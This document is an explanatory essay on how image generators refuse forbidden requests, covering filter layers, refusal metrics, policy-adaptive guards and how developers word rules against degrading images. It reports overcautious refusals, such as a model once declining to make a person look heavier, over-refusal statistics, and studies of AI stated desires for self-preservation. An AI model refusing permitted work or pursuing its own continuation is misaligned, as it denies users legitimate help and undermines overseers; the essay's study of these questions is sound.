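# Abstract safety rules and the robustness of refusal in image generators

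## How image generators are made to refuse

An image generator is an AI system that makes a picture from a written description, called the prompt. The companies that run these systems forbid some uses of them. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image* (2026) is a model card, a document in which a developer describes what a model can do and how it has dealt with the risks. It lists six kinds of content that Google's policies aim to prevent, including sexually explicit content, hate speech and harassment. A program can almost check a rule against explicit pictures, because it can look for nudity. Applying a rule against harassment takes judgement because the rule is abstract, and whether a picture harasses somebody depends on who is in it, what the caption adds and who will receive it.

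Researchers, developers and security companies have spent much of 2025 and 2026 measuring how well refusals hold up under rules like these. Some tests use ordinary requests, and others use jailbreaks, which are requests worded or arranged to make a system produce what its rules forbid. "Refusal" can mean different things in this work, because a commercial generator runs several programs in sequence, any of which can stop a request. A result for one program may not hold for another.

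### From prompt to picture

Many image generators, including OpenAI's DALL·E 2 and DALL·E 3, are diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from pictures. In training, developers add random noise to a captioned picture and have a neural network estimate that noise from the noisy picture and the caption. They do this for millions of pictures, with noise ranging from faint grain to pure static. To make a new picture, the system starts from static, has the network estimate the noise, subtracts part of it and repeats, often dozens of times, until a picture is left. At each step, the network also receives the prompt, which a text encoder has converted into a list of numbers.

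Most systems also exaggerate the prompt's influence. At each step the network makes one estimate with the prompt and one with a blank in its place, and the system works with

blank estimate + w × (prompt estimate − blank estimate)

where w is greater than 1, so that the picture moves further towards the prompt than the plain estimate would take it. A pure diffusion model has no means of answering in words. Text goes in and a picture comes out, so a refusal has to come from some other program around the model.

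In March 2025 OpenAI added an image generator with a different design to ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025), the new generator was autoregressive and built into GPT-4o, the chat model itself. An autoregressive model produces its output piece by piece, with each piece depending on those before it, as a chatbot writes a sentence word by word. In the simplest version, developers convert pictures into tokens, which are small units from a fixed set. The network estimates which token is likely to come next, given the prompt and the tokens so far, then picks one and repeats the process. A decoder turns the finished sequence into pixels. Designs vary, and some use a diffusion component for the last stage. Such a model is "unified" because the same neural network processes all inputs and outputs, as OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) put it. The developer trains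 it on pictures and text together, so it can use what it learned from text about police uniforms or national flags when it generates an image.

Two features of unified models matter for refusal. They can reply in words, so they can be trained to say no. They also accept pictures as input, so a user can supply an ordinary photograph of a real person for them to work from.

### One request, from the chat window to the screen

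Suppose a ChatGPT user uploads a photograph of a colleague who has done nothing wrong and asks for a realistic picture of him leaving the office in handcuffs between two policemen. OpenAI lists "fabricated or compromising depictions of real people" among the things its system should guard against, so the system should block the request at some stage.

In ChatGPT, the user talks to a chat model, a language model that makes pictures by calling an image tool and can decline to make the call. In the addendum, OpenAI calls this the first line of defence and attributes it to "post-training safety measures". Post-training is the stage after a model has learned from its bulk data, when developers shape how it responds. The chat model works from the conversation, so if the user has just explained that he wants to get even with the colleague, it can take that remark into account.

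The next stage is the prompt filter, a separate program that judges the request before any picture exists. In the GPT-4o system, text and image classifiers did this job after the chat model had called the tool. A classifier is a model whose only output is a label or a score. A year later, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) still described safety classifiers at this stage. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, from September 2026, instead describes policy checks by a large language model, along with "special-purpose safety prompts". A classifier usually learns a rule from labelled examples, while a language model can take the rule as a written instruction. This makes it much easier to give the filter an abstract rule, though the filter may not apply it properly.

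OpenAI's rules had been moving in the same direction. With DALL·E, the company had tried to block every picture of a public figure, a blunt rule that can be enforced with little more than a list of names. For GPT-4o, it allowed pictures of adult public figures, kept its limits on violent, hateful and erotic depictions of them, and let them opt out. *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities*, an essay by OpenAI's head of model behaviour at the time of that launch, describes a general shift away from blanket refusals in sensitive areas and towards a policy of preventing real-world harm, which a list of names cannot enforce.

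At the GPT-4o launch, OpenAI compared every uploaded image with a database of known child sexual abuse material and ran a classifier to find abuse images that were not yet in any database. Another classifier sorted uploads into those with no photorealistic person, a photorealistic adult or a photorealistic child, and at launch the system would not edit photographs of children at all. Business Standard's *OpenAI steps up child safety with new image classifier and ChatGPT warnings* reports a newer OpenAI classifier that examines what an image shows instead of relying only on matches with known files, and that is available to outside organisations that OpenAI has vetted.

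None of these checks would stop the handcuffs picture, since a snapshot of a man at his desk passes them all. The sentence about policemen might also pass a text filter, because crime novelists ask for such scenes. A system can detect the harm only by considering the snapshot and the sentence together. The safeguards for Images 2.5 include a combined analysis of uploaded images and prompt that looks for malicious edits. OpenAI's overview of the Images 2.0 safeguards doesn't mention such a step, although that system's monitor also checked all text and image input.

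If the earlier safeguards let the request through, the generator makes the picture and the output filter examines it before the user sees anything. In all three of these OpenAI systems, the output filter includes what the company calls a safety reasoning model or monitor, a multimodal model (one that handles pictures as well as text) that OpenAI trained to reason about its content policies. This is the only safeguard that examines the picture itself, so only it can catch a violation that nobody explicitly requested. But it has no information about the colleague, and a picture of an arrest that happened can look identical to a picture of one that didn't.

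ETV Bharat's *Images 2.6* (2026) reports that on 4 November 2026 OpenAI released a further version that makes animated GIFs and keeps reference images for reuse. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists a system card for it. Animations are presumably harder for the output filter to check than still images, because a sequence can mean something that no single frame does.

For biological risks, OpenAI also reviews conversations after they take place, using automated systems and human reviewers, and suspends some accounts where it finds a pattern of misuse.

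### Changing the generator itself

All these checks leave the generator just as able to produce forbidden images. Developers can also modify the generator itself in at least three ways.

The simplest method is to filter the training data so that the network never learns from certain pictures. For Images 2.5, OpenAI used safety classifiers to keep out harmful or sensitive material, including sexual content involving minors. Google's card for its image model refers readers to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card*, which lists safety filtering as a step in data preparation. Filtering works best when the forbidden content is visually distinctive. It does not prevent a harmful picture of a colleague, because a model that has learned faces, offices and police uniforms can combine them, and removing all three from the data would leave a very poor image generator.

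Concept erasure works on a model that has already finished training. The developer picks a concept, such as nudity or a certain painter's style, and trains the network a little further so that the words for it lose their effect. One well-known method for diffusion models turns the guidance formula round. A frozen copy of the original network supplies its estimates, and the new network learns, whenever the concept is in the prompt, to output

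blank estimate − h × (concept estimate − blank estimate)

with h a positive number. Guidance pushes the picture towards the prompt; here the training builds a push away from the concept into the network's weights, the numbers that fix its behaviour. Afterwards the model still draws something, but with the concept missing or garbled. Erasure needs a concept that a developer can point to. "Handcuffs" would do. "An arrest that never happened" would not, because nothing in the picture corresponds to it. OpenAI mentions no concept erasure in its cards for GPT-4o image generation, Images 2.0 and Images 2.5, and Google's lists of safeguards do not include it either.

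The third method is safe completion, in which the system answers a prohibited request with a harmless version of it. OpenAI says it trained the "thinking" mode of Images 2.0, which reasons and can search the web before it draws, to transform adversarial requests into safe ones. The man who wanted an image of his colleague in handcuffs might instead get an obvious cartoon of two policemen and an invented suspect. A developer can train a model in the older style of refusal by judging only the request, but training it to complete safely requires a person or an automated system to grade the resulting image, since the same request can produce a harmless image or a harmful one.

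*A Safety Report*, an outside assessment of several companies' models, describes the alternative as "implicit sanitization", in which Google's Nano Banana Pro modifies prompts to produce safer pictures. The report describes a competitor, Seedream 4.5, as following a "block-or-leak" strategy, in which the filter either stops the request or lets the picture through unsoftened. It is hard to tell from outside which part of a system does the softening, because a separate program that rewrites the prompt and a generator trained to draw something milder would produce much the same pictures.

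Google does not say in what order its safeguards act on a request or what material each of them gets. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Image Model Card* (2025), which covers Nano Banana Pro, and the Gemini 3.1 Flash Image card, which covers its successor Nano Banana 2, list the same safeguards, and the list is similar to OpenAI's. Google filters the training data and uses conditional pre-training, which usually means labelling the training material for some property, such as toxicity, so that developers can later steer the model towards the clean label. It then uses supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates good answers, and reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for answers that score well. The cards also list safety policies and, in the finished product, safety filters. Google's products have since moved on to Nano Banana 2.1, which began to reach the Google Pics editing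 app on 16 November 2026, according to Gangwar's *Google Pics gets Nano Banana 2.1 for sharper text* (2026).

### Refusal training and filters

Strictly speaking, refusal training teaches a model to decline requests that break the rules or to alter them to make them safe. Only two of the safeguards above do this.

| Safeguard | What it works on | What the user gets | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat model declines to call the image tool | The conversation | A refusal in words | Refusal training |
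| Safe completion | The request, and what the model makes of it | A milder picture | Refusal training |
| Prompt filter | The request, before a picture exists | No picture | Separate filter |
| Check on uploads | The uploaded picture, alone or with the prompt | No picture | Separate filter |
| Output filter | The finished picture | No picture | Separate filter |
| Filtered training data | Pictures and captions before training | A picture, perhaps a poor one | Limit on what the generator can draw |
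| Concept erasure | The trained network's weights | A picture without the concept | Limit on what the generator can draw |

Developers also train their filters to classify users' requests or the generator's pictures. This training does not change the generator.

Press reports understandably treat these as the same thing. A user whose request fails gets no picture, whichever program stopped it, and "ChatGPT refused" is a fair description of the experience. OpenAI's terms add to the confusion. In 2025 the company used "chat model refusals" for the chat model's trained behaviour. In its cards for Images 2.0 and 2.5, "upstream refusals" come from the prompt filter, and the cards no longer list the chat model's own refusals as a layer. The chat model does still refuse, since OpenAI writes that its GPT-5.6 chat models "are trained to be safe" and treats the classifiers that run beside them as an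 addition. When OpenAI said at the GPT-4o launch that it had "added a refusal" for pictures in the style of living artists, it did not say which part of the system would refuse.

A company can replace a filter overnight without changing the model, whereas changing a trained behaviour requires more training. If a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone who downloads them also gets the trained behaviour, although further training can remove it. They do not get a filter that runs on the developer's servers. When a newspaper writes that a jailbreak "broke the model's safety training", the attack may only have got past a filter.

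### Four measures

Suppose a tester sends a generator 1,000 requests, of which 200 are attacks and 800 are allowed by the rules. The generator produces a picture for every request. A judge finds that 100 of the attacks produced rule-breaking pictures and the other 100 produced harmless ones. An output filter then blocks 80 of the 100 rule-breaking pictures and, by mistake, 40 pictures from allowed requests, for a total of 120.

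Recall is the share of real violations that the filter catches, here 80 out of 100, or 80%. Precision is the share of flagged items that are real violations, 80 out of 120, or 67%. The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts that give the attacker a rule-breaking picture, 20 out of 200, or 10%. Over-refusal is the share of allowed requests the system declines, 40 out of 800, or 5%.

These numbers can change independently. Suppose the developer adds safe completion but leaves the filter alone, and only 20 of the 200 attacks now yield a violation. The filter catches 16 of the 20, so recall is still 80%, and the attack success rate drops to 2%. Precision also drops, to 29%, because the filter now flags only 16 real violations alongside the same 40 false alarms. Anyone who looked at precision alone would conclude that the filter had got worse.

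A developer can also deliberately trade precision for recall. OpenAI tuned the classifier that detects children in uploaded photographs to label doubtful cases "child", so it sometimes misclassifies young-looking adults as children.

OpenAI's cards use different metrics. For Images 2.0, the company reported recall, counting a violation as caught if either the prompt filter or the image filter flagged it. For Images 2.5, it reported the shares of all its attack prompts that ended in a safe image, a block, or a violation shown to the user. The last of these is an attack success rate. The two cards' headline figures are therefore not comparable, though OpenAI also ran the later test on Images 2.0 as a baseline. The 2025 addendum measured over-refusal, which the two later cards omit. The nearest equivalent in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card*, which covers a text model, is "unjustified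 refusals". Google measures these only on borderline prompts, where a cautious system will look worse than it does across everyday requests.

All four measures depend on deciding which pictures break the rules. For Images 2.0, another AI model judged each picture ten times, and OpenAI used the consensus. Repeating the judgement evens out random errors but doesn't correct a misunderstanding that affects all ten. An abstract rule has to be interpreted by both the grader and the filter it is grading, and if both misread it in the same way, a picture that breaks the rule is counted as safe.

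## Abstract rules and the checkable criteria that replace them

A filter and its grader are less likely to make the same mistake about a rule that needs little interpretation. Developers can therefore try to replace an abstract rule with a checkable criterion, which names a feature that a person or program can look for in the prompt or the picture. This works much better for some rules than for others, depending on what makes them abstract.

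### What makes a rule abstract

A rule about pictures is abstract if a person can see everything in a picture and still not know whether it complies, because compliance depends on something the pixels do not show.

One copy of a picture can break an abstract rule while an identical copy complies. For example, a generated picture might show a real man asleep on a park bench with an empty bottle beside him. It breaks a rule against depicting people without their agreement if he didn't consent, and it may break a rule against false claims if he never passed out on that bench. Under a rule against harassment, the maker's intent matters, since a friend who wants to tease him and a stranger who wants him sacked could produce the same file. Whether the picture breaks a rule against causing distress depends on who sees it and how they take it.

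A rule against undignified pictures is abstract in another way, because it calls for an evaluation. Two people who agree about every detail of a scene may still disagree about whether the picture is undignified, just as people often disagree about whether an image is harmful.

A rule can be vague, broad or strict without being abstract. "No large amounts of blood" is vague because "large" is undefined, but everything needed to apply the rule is in the picture, and a measurement would settle it. "No animals" is broad because it excludes millions of harmless pictures, but it is easy to apply. "No blood at all, even from a shaving cut" is strict, which if anything makes it easier to check. "Do not show police arresting a named person unless the arrest took place" is abstract, even though it is narrow, fairly precise and lenient towards true pictures.

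A developer can add a threshold to a vague rule, but an abstract rule depends on information that isn't in the picture. The developer has to find that information elsewhere, let a person or a model guess it, or adopt a different rule that gives roughly the same results.

### Rewriting a rule until a model can check it

*MLLM-as-a-Judge for Image Safety without Human Labeling* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes CLUE, a method for adopting a different rule. It is meant to let a multimodal model judge images against a written list of rules without first training on images that people have labelled. Nine of the fourteen rules cover nudity and sexual poses, and the other five cover injured, burning or dead bodies.

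First, a language model rates each rule for objectiveness on a scale from 1 to 10. Any rule that scores below 9 is rewritten until it reaches 9. Half of the original fourteen rules scored below 9. The ratings are only approximate. The rule against showing somebody in a shower or bath scored 10 in the original list and 9 in the rewritten one, even though its wording was the same in both.

One of the rules that needed rewriting concerned fatal injuries. The original, which scored 7, forbade bloody injuries that "appear shocking" and seem likely to cause imminent death. The rewritten rule omits the shock and ties the prospect of death to the severity of the injury, which raised the score to 9. Applying it still takes a rough medical judgement, but a person can usually make that from the picture without guessing how viewers would react.

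Suppose the system has to judge a picture of a soldier lying on the ground after a fall, with some blood on his sleeve.

1. **Relevance.** A small model called CLIP converts the picture and each rule into lists of numbers and measures how similar they are. The system skips every rule whose similarity to the picture is 0.22 or less. The rule about bathing should drop out here, while the rule about fatal injuries stays.

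2. **Preconditions.** A language model has already split the injury rule into parts. A person or an animal must be visible, the body must have visible, bloody injuries, and those injuries must seem to cause imminent death. The picture breaks the rule only if all of this is true.

3. **Quick answers.** The multimodal model gets a yes-or-no question about each precondition. The system doesn't simply take the answer. It reads off the probability that the model assigns to each word and calculates

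   s = P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no))

A fixed cut-off of 0.5 works badly. One large model, InternVL2-76B, scored below 0.5 on the imminent-death question for many pictures that did show fatal injuries, because it assigns such content a low probability whatever the picture. The system therefore asks the same question without the picture, which gives a baseline score s₀ to compare with the original score s. It accepts the precondition if s − s₀ is more than 0.8 × (1 − s₀) and rejects it if s − s₀ is less than −0.3 × s₀. If the baseline is 0.2, a score above 0.84 means yes and a score below 0.14 means no. A score of 0.5 for the soldier would fall between these thresholds, so the system would neither accept nor reject the precondition.

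4. **A second picture.** Where an object detector can find the main subject, the system removes it from the picture and asks again. If the score falls by more than 0.6, the subject itself must have produced the high score, and the system accepts the precondition. This guards against misleading surroundings. In one of the paper's examples, a smaller model reported that an animal's throat had been slit when the blood was on the ground and the animal's legs. Removing the soldier can lower a score of 0.5 by at most 0.5, so his case remains open.

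5. **Reasoning.** Only now does the model reason in writing about the precondition, and then summarise its verdict. It should find that a bloody sleeve does not indicate imminent death, in which case the picture passes.

Wang and colleagues tested the method on about 1,400 pictures made with an image generator. For each rewritten rule, they made 40 to 60 pictures that break it and as many that nearly break it. With InternVL2-76B as the judge, CLUE classified 94.8% of the pictures correctly. The same model classified 85.5% correctly when it was given all fourteen rules in one question, and 71.8% when it was asked only whether the picture showed anything unsuitable for public viewing.

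Clearer rules only partly explain the 94.8% accuracy. With a smaller model, accuracy fell from 87.4% to 82.7% when the researchers stopped splitting rules into preconditions, and to 66.6% when they removed the step that corrects the quick answers for bias. A developer who rewrites the rules and then just asks a model whether each picture complies should expect much less than 94.8%.

Wang and colleagues tested rewriting on its own for only one rule. The original forbade people in swimwear or underwear from posing with their legs apart "in a suggestive way", and the replacement forbids an angle of more than 90 degrees between the legs. Accuracy was 74.0% with the original and 98.0% with the replacement, on 50 violating and 50 borderline pictures for each rule. With that many pictures, the 24-point gap is too large to attribute to chance. But they generated the pictures to fit the rules, so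 the test measures how consistently a model applies a rule, not whether the new rule forbids the right pictures. A competitive diver can exceed 90 degrees in mid-air, and a pose can be suggestive at 60. Users can change the angle, but reducing one of these errors will increase the other.

CLUE performed worse on some individual rules than its average suggests. On the fatal-injury rule, it classified 96.3% of pictures correctly, while the plain question about public viewing produced the right answer for every picture. The plain question also gave better results on three of the five rules about injury and death. CLUE had the harder task, because its answer counted only if it identified the right rule, but the model evidently didn't need written criteria to recognise a fatal wound as unsuitable. On the rule against two people touching each other on a bed, CLUE caught all of the violations and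 the plain question caught none. Many such pictures are innocent, so a model has no reason to object to them unless it is given the rule. Written criteria seem to help most where the developer's rules differ from the model's default judgment.

CLUE is also too slow for a chatbot. With InternVL2-76B, it took about 102 seconds per picture on four Nvidia A100 processors. Wang and colleagues suggest using it to label training pictures for a smaller, faster filter.

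A more serious limit is that none of the fourteen original rules depends on consent, truth or the maker's intent. They contain evaluations ("suggestive") and effects on viewers ("shocking"), and visible features can stand in for both. To block the picture of the innocent colleague in handcuffs, a developer could forbid all realistic pictures of private individuals in handcuffs. A model could easily check this rule, but the rule would block an accurate picture of a real arrest and allow a picture of the same colleague in a prison cell. OpenAI's old ban on pictures of public figures was a substitute of this kind, and the company dropped it.

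### Guards that take the rules as input

Even a well-written list of rules goes out of date. A company may forbid something new after a scandal, or want different rules for a children's app and a newsroom. A classifier trained on the old rules keeps applying them. Wang and colleagues tested LLaVA Guard, an existing safety model, on a set of pictures where about half were violations, and it classified 61.2% correctly. They had not retrained it for their rules, so the result is better evidence about fixed training than about LLaVA Guard itself.

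Several research groups have therefore built guards (filter models that sit beside a generator or a chatbot) that take the policy and the picture together as input. *SafeVision* (Xu, Pan and colleagues, 2025) presented one that can apply a changed policy without retraining. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (Piao, Yan and colleagues, 2026) presented another that takes both inputs, so a policy that permits sexual content changes which pictures pass.

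*PolicyShiftGuard* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) treats acceptability as a relation between a picture and the policy in force. A picture x has a set of attributes A(x), such as "shows a real weapon", "shows graphic violence" and "comes from the news or an archive". A policy is a function f that turns these attributes into a verdict, so f(A(x)) is either block or pass. A family app might block all graphic violence while a newspaper exempts news pictures, so a graphic news photograph would pass at the newspaper but not in the app.

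The arrangement separates describing an image from judging it, but some of these attributes are not really visible. Whether an image is a news picture depends on its origin, and an image generator can imitate the look of a press photograph. Song and colleagues had three multimodal models label the attributes, and all three agreed on 97.5% of about 475,000 labels. That agreement is weak evidence of a picture's origin, because all three may associate the same visual features with news. A rule that exempts news pictures is therefore still abstract, because labeling a picture as news still takes guesswork.

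Their benchmark has 2,000 questions about 265 pictures, and nearly every picture appears under at least one policy that allows it and one that forbids it. F1, the usual measure, can mislead on such a test. It is twice the product of precision and recall, divided by their sum. If half the correct answers are "block", a guard that blocks everything has 50% precision and 100% recall, which gives it an F1 of 0.67. Song and colleagues therefore also score pairs of questions about the same picture with opposite right answers, giving credit only if the guard gets both right. A guard that blocks everything gets zero on this paired score.

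Existing guards had paired scores close to zero. GuardReasoner-VL-3B, a specialised safety model, had an F1 of 0.59 but a paired score of 3%. General models did better, with paired scores of 46% for GPT-5.4 and 51% for Gemini 3 Flash. The guard that Song and colleagues trained on such pairs reached 72%, but its accuracy dropped from 86% to 70% on policies that were not in its training data, where Gemini 3 Flash got 78%. Even with the rules spelled out, people's answers matched the official ones on only 89% of the questions.

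Song and colleagues also found that nudity and violence were easier for many models than privacy, brands, regulated goods and text inside pictures. They attribute this to the finer details and exceptions in the harder categories. For example, a gun is recognizable under any policy, but a name and address on an envelope may be private information or a prop.

The largest project of this kind is *SingGuard* (Bai, He and colleagues, 2026), from Ant Group, the Chinese company behind Alipay. It describes a family of guards that check text and images against whatever rules the operator supplies. In slow mode, the guard goes through the active rules one at a time and marks each as hit, not hit or not applicable. It returns "safe" only after it has checked every rule without a hit. The developers trained it on items paired with altered policies and recalculated the correct answer each time, so that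 memorising which pictures are bad would not be enough.

The company's own tests include six kinds of images, which the guard had to judge without accompanying text. The table gives F1 scores for SingGuard's 8-billion-parameter version, a general model of the same size, GPT-5.1, and the best model tested.

| Type of image | SingGuard-8B | Qwen3-VL-8B | GPT-5.1 | Best of any model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
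| Violence | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| Weapons | 0.97 | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.98 |
| Crime scenes | 0.92 | 0.54 | 0.84 | 0.94 |
| Pornography | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| Hateful memes | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Mixed unsafe images | 0.79 | 0.48 | 0.54 | 0.84 |

Hateful memes come closest to an abstract rule, since a harmless photograph and a harmless sentence can be hateful together. In Bai and colleagues' results, GPT-5.1 scores 0.878 on memes, the best of its six scores. This contradicts their statements that memes are the hardest category for every model and that no model scores above 0.87 on them. Every model's score on the mixed set is also lower than the best score on memes.

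SingGuard beats the general model of the same size by 17 points on violence and 14 on weapons, but by only 5 on memes. Specialised training seems to bring scores on violence and weapons close to perfect, but to help much less when the model has to interpret meaning. The tests themselves may explain part of the difference. SingGuard's developers trained it on the training portions of some of the same collections, and a perfect score on violence suggests that test set is easy. Memes also don't test rules about consent or truth, because their words are inside the picture.

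SingGuard did considerably worse when the rules changed. On 2,000 items with altered policies, its slow mode was right 74% of the time, against 65% for the general model Qwen3-VL-8B. When a new rule banned previously acceptable content, SingGuard caught 57% of violations and Qwen3-VL-8B caught 38%, so an operator who adds a ban can expect SingGuard to miss about two in five violations. When a new rule allowed previously banned content, SingGuard was right 72% of the time and Qwen3-VL-8B 74%.

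It is unclear whether guards should reason at length before they decide. Under altered policies, SingGuard's slow mode was about two points more accurate than its fast mode, but it took 7.3 seconds per item instead of 0.4. Song and colleagues' guard did better without reasoning, with an average F1 of 0.77 when trained to answer at once and 0.65 when trained to reason first. The two studies used different models and training methods, which may explain the disagreement.

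An operator can give a guard like SingGuard the rule "do not degrade anyone", and the guard will return a verdict, but the rule is still abstract. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that ambiguous, incomplete or conflicting rules can make the guard's judgements inconsistent. A model may also recognise a violation and still generate the image.

### One general principle or a long list

If a model has to interpret the rule anyway, a developer might prefer to give it one broad principle instead of a list. The best-known experiment on this, *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (Kundu, Bai and colleagues, 2023), involved text models. It came from Anthropic, which had developed a training method called Constitutional AI. In that method, a language model reads two answers to the same question and uses a written principle to pick the better one. Thousands of these choices train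 a preference model to score answers, and the scores then train the chatbot.

Kundu and colleagues trained one preference model on principles aimed at five specific traits, including stated desires for power and self-preservation. They trained another on nine versions of a single idea, roughly that the AI should do what is best for humanity. In tests of nine traits related to the original five, the general model did nearly as well as the specific one on some. It did poorly on statements in which an AI claims an identity of its own, preferring the harmless answer about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They suggest that this trait is less connected to the good of humanity.

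The general principle also worked for kinds of harm it wasn't written to address. The preference model trained on it was better than one trained on human judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness at picking the less toxic or unethical of two answers. A chatbot trained with the general principle and examples of helpful answers was nearly as harmless as one whose training had targeted harmful content directly. Without the helpful examples, the chatbot became evasive as training continued.

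This is the strongest evidence for general principles. A developer who works trait by trait has to foresee each problem and write questions and principles for it, but a capable model given a general principle can recognise a new problem as an instance of it. For the subtler traits, however, the general principle worked only in the largest model tested, which had 175 billion parameters, and failed in one with 52 billion. The multimodal models that now judge images are much more capable than those of 2023, so this limit may matter less today, though the experiment does not show that.

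The preference models in these tests had to decide which of two answers was better, while an output filter usually sees one picture and has to decide whether it is bad enough to block. It's often easy to say which of two pictures is more degrading but hard to say whether either is degrading enough to forbid, so success at comparison may not carry over to filtering.

Kundu and colleagues themselves raise the main objection, that a very short constitution leaves important moral questions to an opaque model. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), a legal analysis, develops the point. A model that reads "good for humanity" will supply the meaning from its training data. That meaning may favour the perspectives best represented there, and the developer may find this hard to detect before release. A rule about a 90-degree angle lets anybody see what the developer has decided and argue with it.

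Defenders of general principles reply that a list covers only what its writers thought of. The rewritten list from Wang and colleagues, for example, forbids pictures of burning or decayed bodies, visible internal organs, fatal bloody injuries, and deaths from gunfire, explosions or stab wounds. A realistic picture of a drowned man breaks none of these rules. Neither does a cartoon that compares an ethnic group to vermin, because the list has no rule about hatred. SingGuard is designed so that it may label content safe when the active policy does not cover the risk.

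Adding more rules helps, but each new rule sets another limit that people can get close to without breaking it. A longer list also takes longer to check. CLUE limits the checking time with a relevance step, which removed 67% of the rules in testing but also discarded 3.4% of the rules that pictures had broken.

General principles also have gaps, but you can't find them just by reading the principle. The plain question about public viewing, a very general rule, caught all the fatal injuries but none of the couples touching on a bed. Whether the second result is a failure or reasonable depends on whether the rule about beds was justified. Wang and colleagues used their rewritten rules as the standard of correctness, so their test counted it as a failure. A fair comparison would need pictures that people had judged without reference to either the list or the principle.

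Kundu and colleagues conclude that general and specific rules are both useful, since specific ones gave them finer control over particular harms. An image filter could combine them by checking a list of specific rules first, then applying a general rule to pictures the list does not cover. That might catch the picture of the drowned man, but it would also give the model back some of the discretion that the rewriting was meant to remove. The developer would have to test how the model uses that discretion on those pictures.

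## "Do not produce degrading images" as a rule

A ban on degrading images leaves the model with a great deal of discretion. To degrade people is to treat or present them as worth less than others. A picture can show someone being degraded, as a photograph of a guard leading a prisoner on a leash does. It can also degrade someone itself, as a doctored photograph of a colleague does when people pass it round the office. A filter that looks for humiliating scenes will catch the photograph of the prisoner, although whoever published it may have wanted to expose the guard. The filter may well miss the doctored photograph, because it might show only a man in a silly hat.

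### What the word asks a system to judge

Suppose a picture shows a man in a dunce's cap, standing in the corner of an office while other people laugh. If a generator invented the man, the picture humiliates no particular person, though it might still demean a group if his clothes mark him as a member. If he is a real person, consent and audience matter, as they do under other abstract rules. He may have ordered the picture himself for his leaving party, but that consent doesn't cover a friend sending it to his next employer. What the scene implies about him also matters, since a charity could print the same picture on a poster against workplace bullying, where it would reflect badly on the people laughing rather than on him.

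A filter can't detect consent in a picture, so a developer needs a substitute for it, and OpenAI's *Creating with Sora safely* describes one. Users of Sora, OpenAI's video generator, can upload photographs of family and friends after attesting that the people in them have agreed. A program can check whether a user has attested but not whether the attestation is true, and somebody who wants to humiliate a colleague will probably be willing to lie. If the colleague complains, though, OpenAI can punish the false attestation as a clear breach.

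The dead cannot consent to being depicted. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Halts Depictions of MLK After ‘Disrespectful’ Videos* (2025) reports that OpenAI paused depictions of Martin Luther King Jr. after his estate complained about "disrespectful" videos made by Sora users. One fake video showed him swearing. A video of a man swearing isn't generally degrading, but this one offends because of what viewers know about King. OpenAI acknowledged strong free-speech interests in depicting historical figures, but concluded that public figures and their families should ultimately control the use of their likeness. That gives them the decision without defining what counts as disrespectful.

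### How developers word the rule

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), which took effect on 20 November, do not ban degrading images as such. They forbid "threats, intimidation, harassment, or defamation", non-consensual intimate content, and the use of a person's likeness without consent "in ways that could confuse authenticity". The authenticity condition makes the likeness rule narrower than the one in the company's July 2025 guidelines, *Creating images and videos in line with our policies*, which required explicit consent to edit pictures of any real individual. An obvious cartoon of the man in the dunce's cap would break the current policies only if it amounted to harassment or defamation. The closest rule to a ban on degradation forbids users from shaming or stigmatising minors for their body type or appearance.

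The *Community Guidelines* of Midjourney, a popular image generator, forbid images that are "inherently disrespectful, aggressive, or otherwise abusive". They also forbid imagery of real people that "could be used to harass, abuse, defame, or otherwise harm", and content that people can view as "in some way derogatory to a community". Users of Midjourney's Editor, a tool for altering pictures, may not make images "intended to offend, deceive, or maliciously harm others".

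These phrases set different tests. "Inherently" concerns the picture's content, "could be used" what somebody might do with it, "intended" its maker's purpose, and "derogatory to a community" largely how its audience sees it. The dunce's cap picture passes the intent test if the man's friends made it for his party, but it fails the possible-use test, as almost any picture of a real person would.

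A filter cannot enforce all of this, and Midjourney warns that an input may be forbidden even if its automatic system lets it through. The company also reserves the right to act against users who violate the "spirit" of the guidelines. A filter could check some of its other rules. For example, Midjourney counts images of people in showers or on toilets as adult content, which excludes one common sort of humiliating picture but also harmless images such as shower gel advertisements.

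Adobe's generative AI guidelines (2026) contain a narrower rule against hateful or highly offensive content that "attacks or dehumanizes a group" based on race, religion, disability, age or certain other traits. The list specifies which groups a filter should look for, but "dehumanizes" still requires interpretation. The clause also does not cover a man whose colleagues humiliate him only because they dislike him.

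Refusing too readily under such rules can insult people. According to *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities*, OpenAI's model used to refuse requests to make a person's eyes look more Asian, because it had no clear guidelines on offensive content. The Decoder's *OpenAI outlines new image generation rules for ChatGPT* mentions similar refusals to make a person heavier. OpenAI reconsidered these refusals, which implied that the traits themselves were offensive. But a user who wants to mock an overweight colleague can type the same request as one who wants a more accurate portrait.

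### Satire, documentary scenes and edited photographs

Political cartoonists degrade people on purpose. A cartoon might show a prime minister as a baby being spoon-fed by an oil executive. It is degrading in the ordinary sense because it presents her as helpless and bought, but many people would defend it because she holds power and the cartoon criticizes how she uses it. Midjourney's guidelines prohibit "offensive or inflammatory images of celebrities or public figures", which seems to cover the cartoon. OpenAI's policies probably allow it, since nobody would mistake it for a photograph. Adobe's clause doesn't apply, because the target is one politician.

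*Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities* acknowledges that the lines between news, satire and the interests of the person depicted can blur. OpenAI keeps an opt-out list for public figures, so it doesn't have to decide who is important enough to be depicted without their consent. But a prime minister who dislikes a cartoon can use the list to opt out of all satire, which makes it most useful to some of the people satire exists to criticise.

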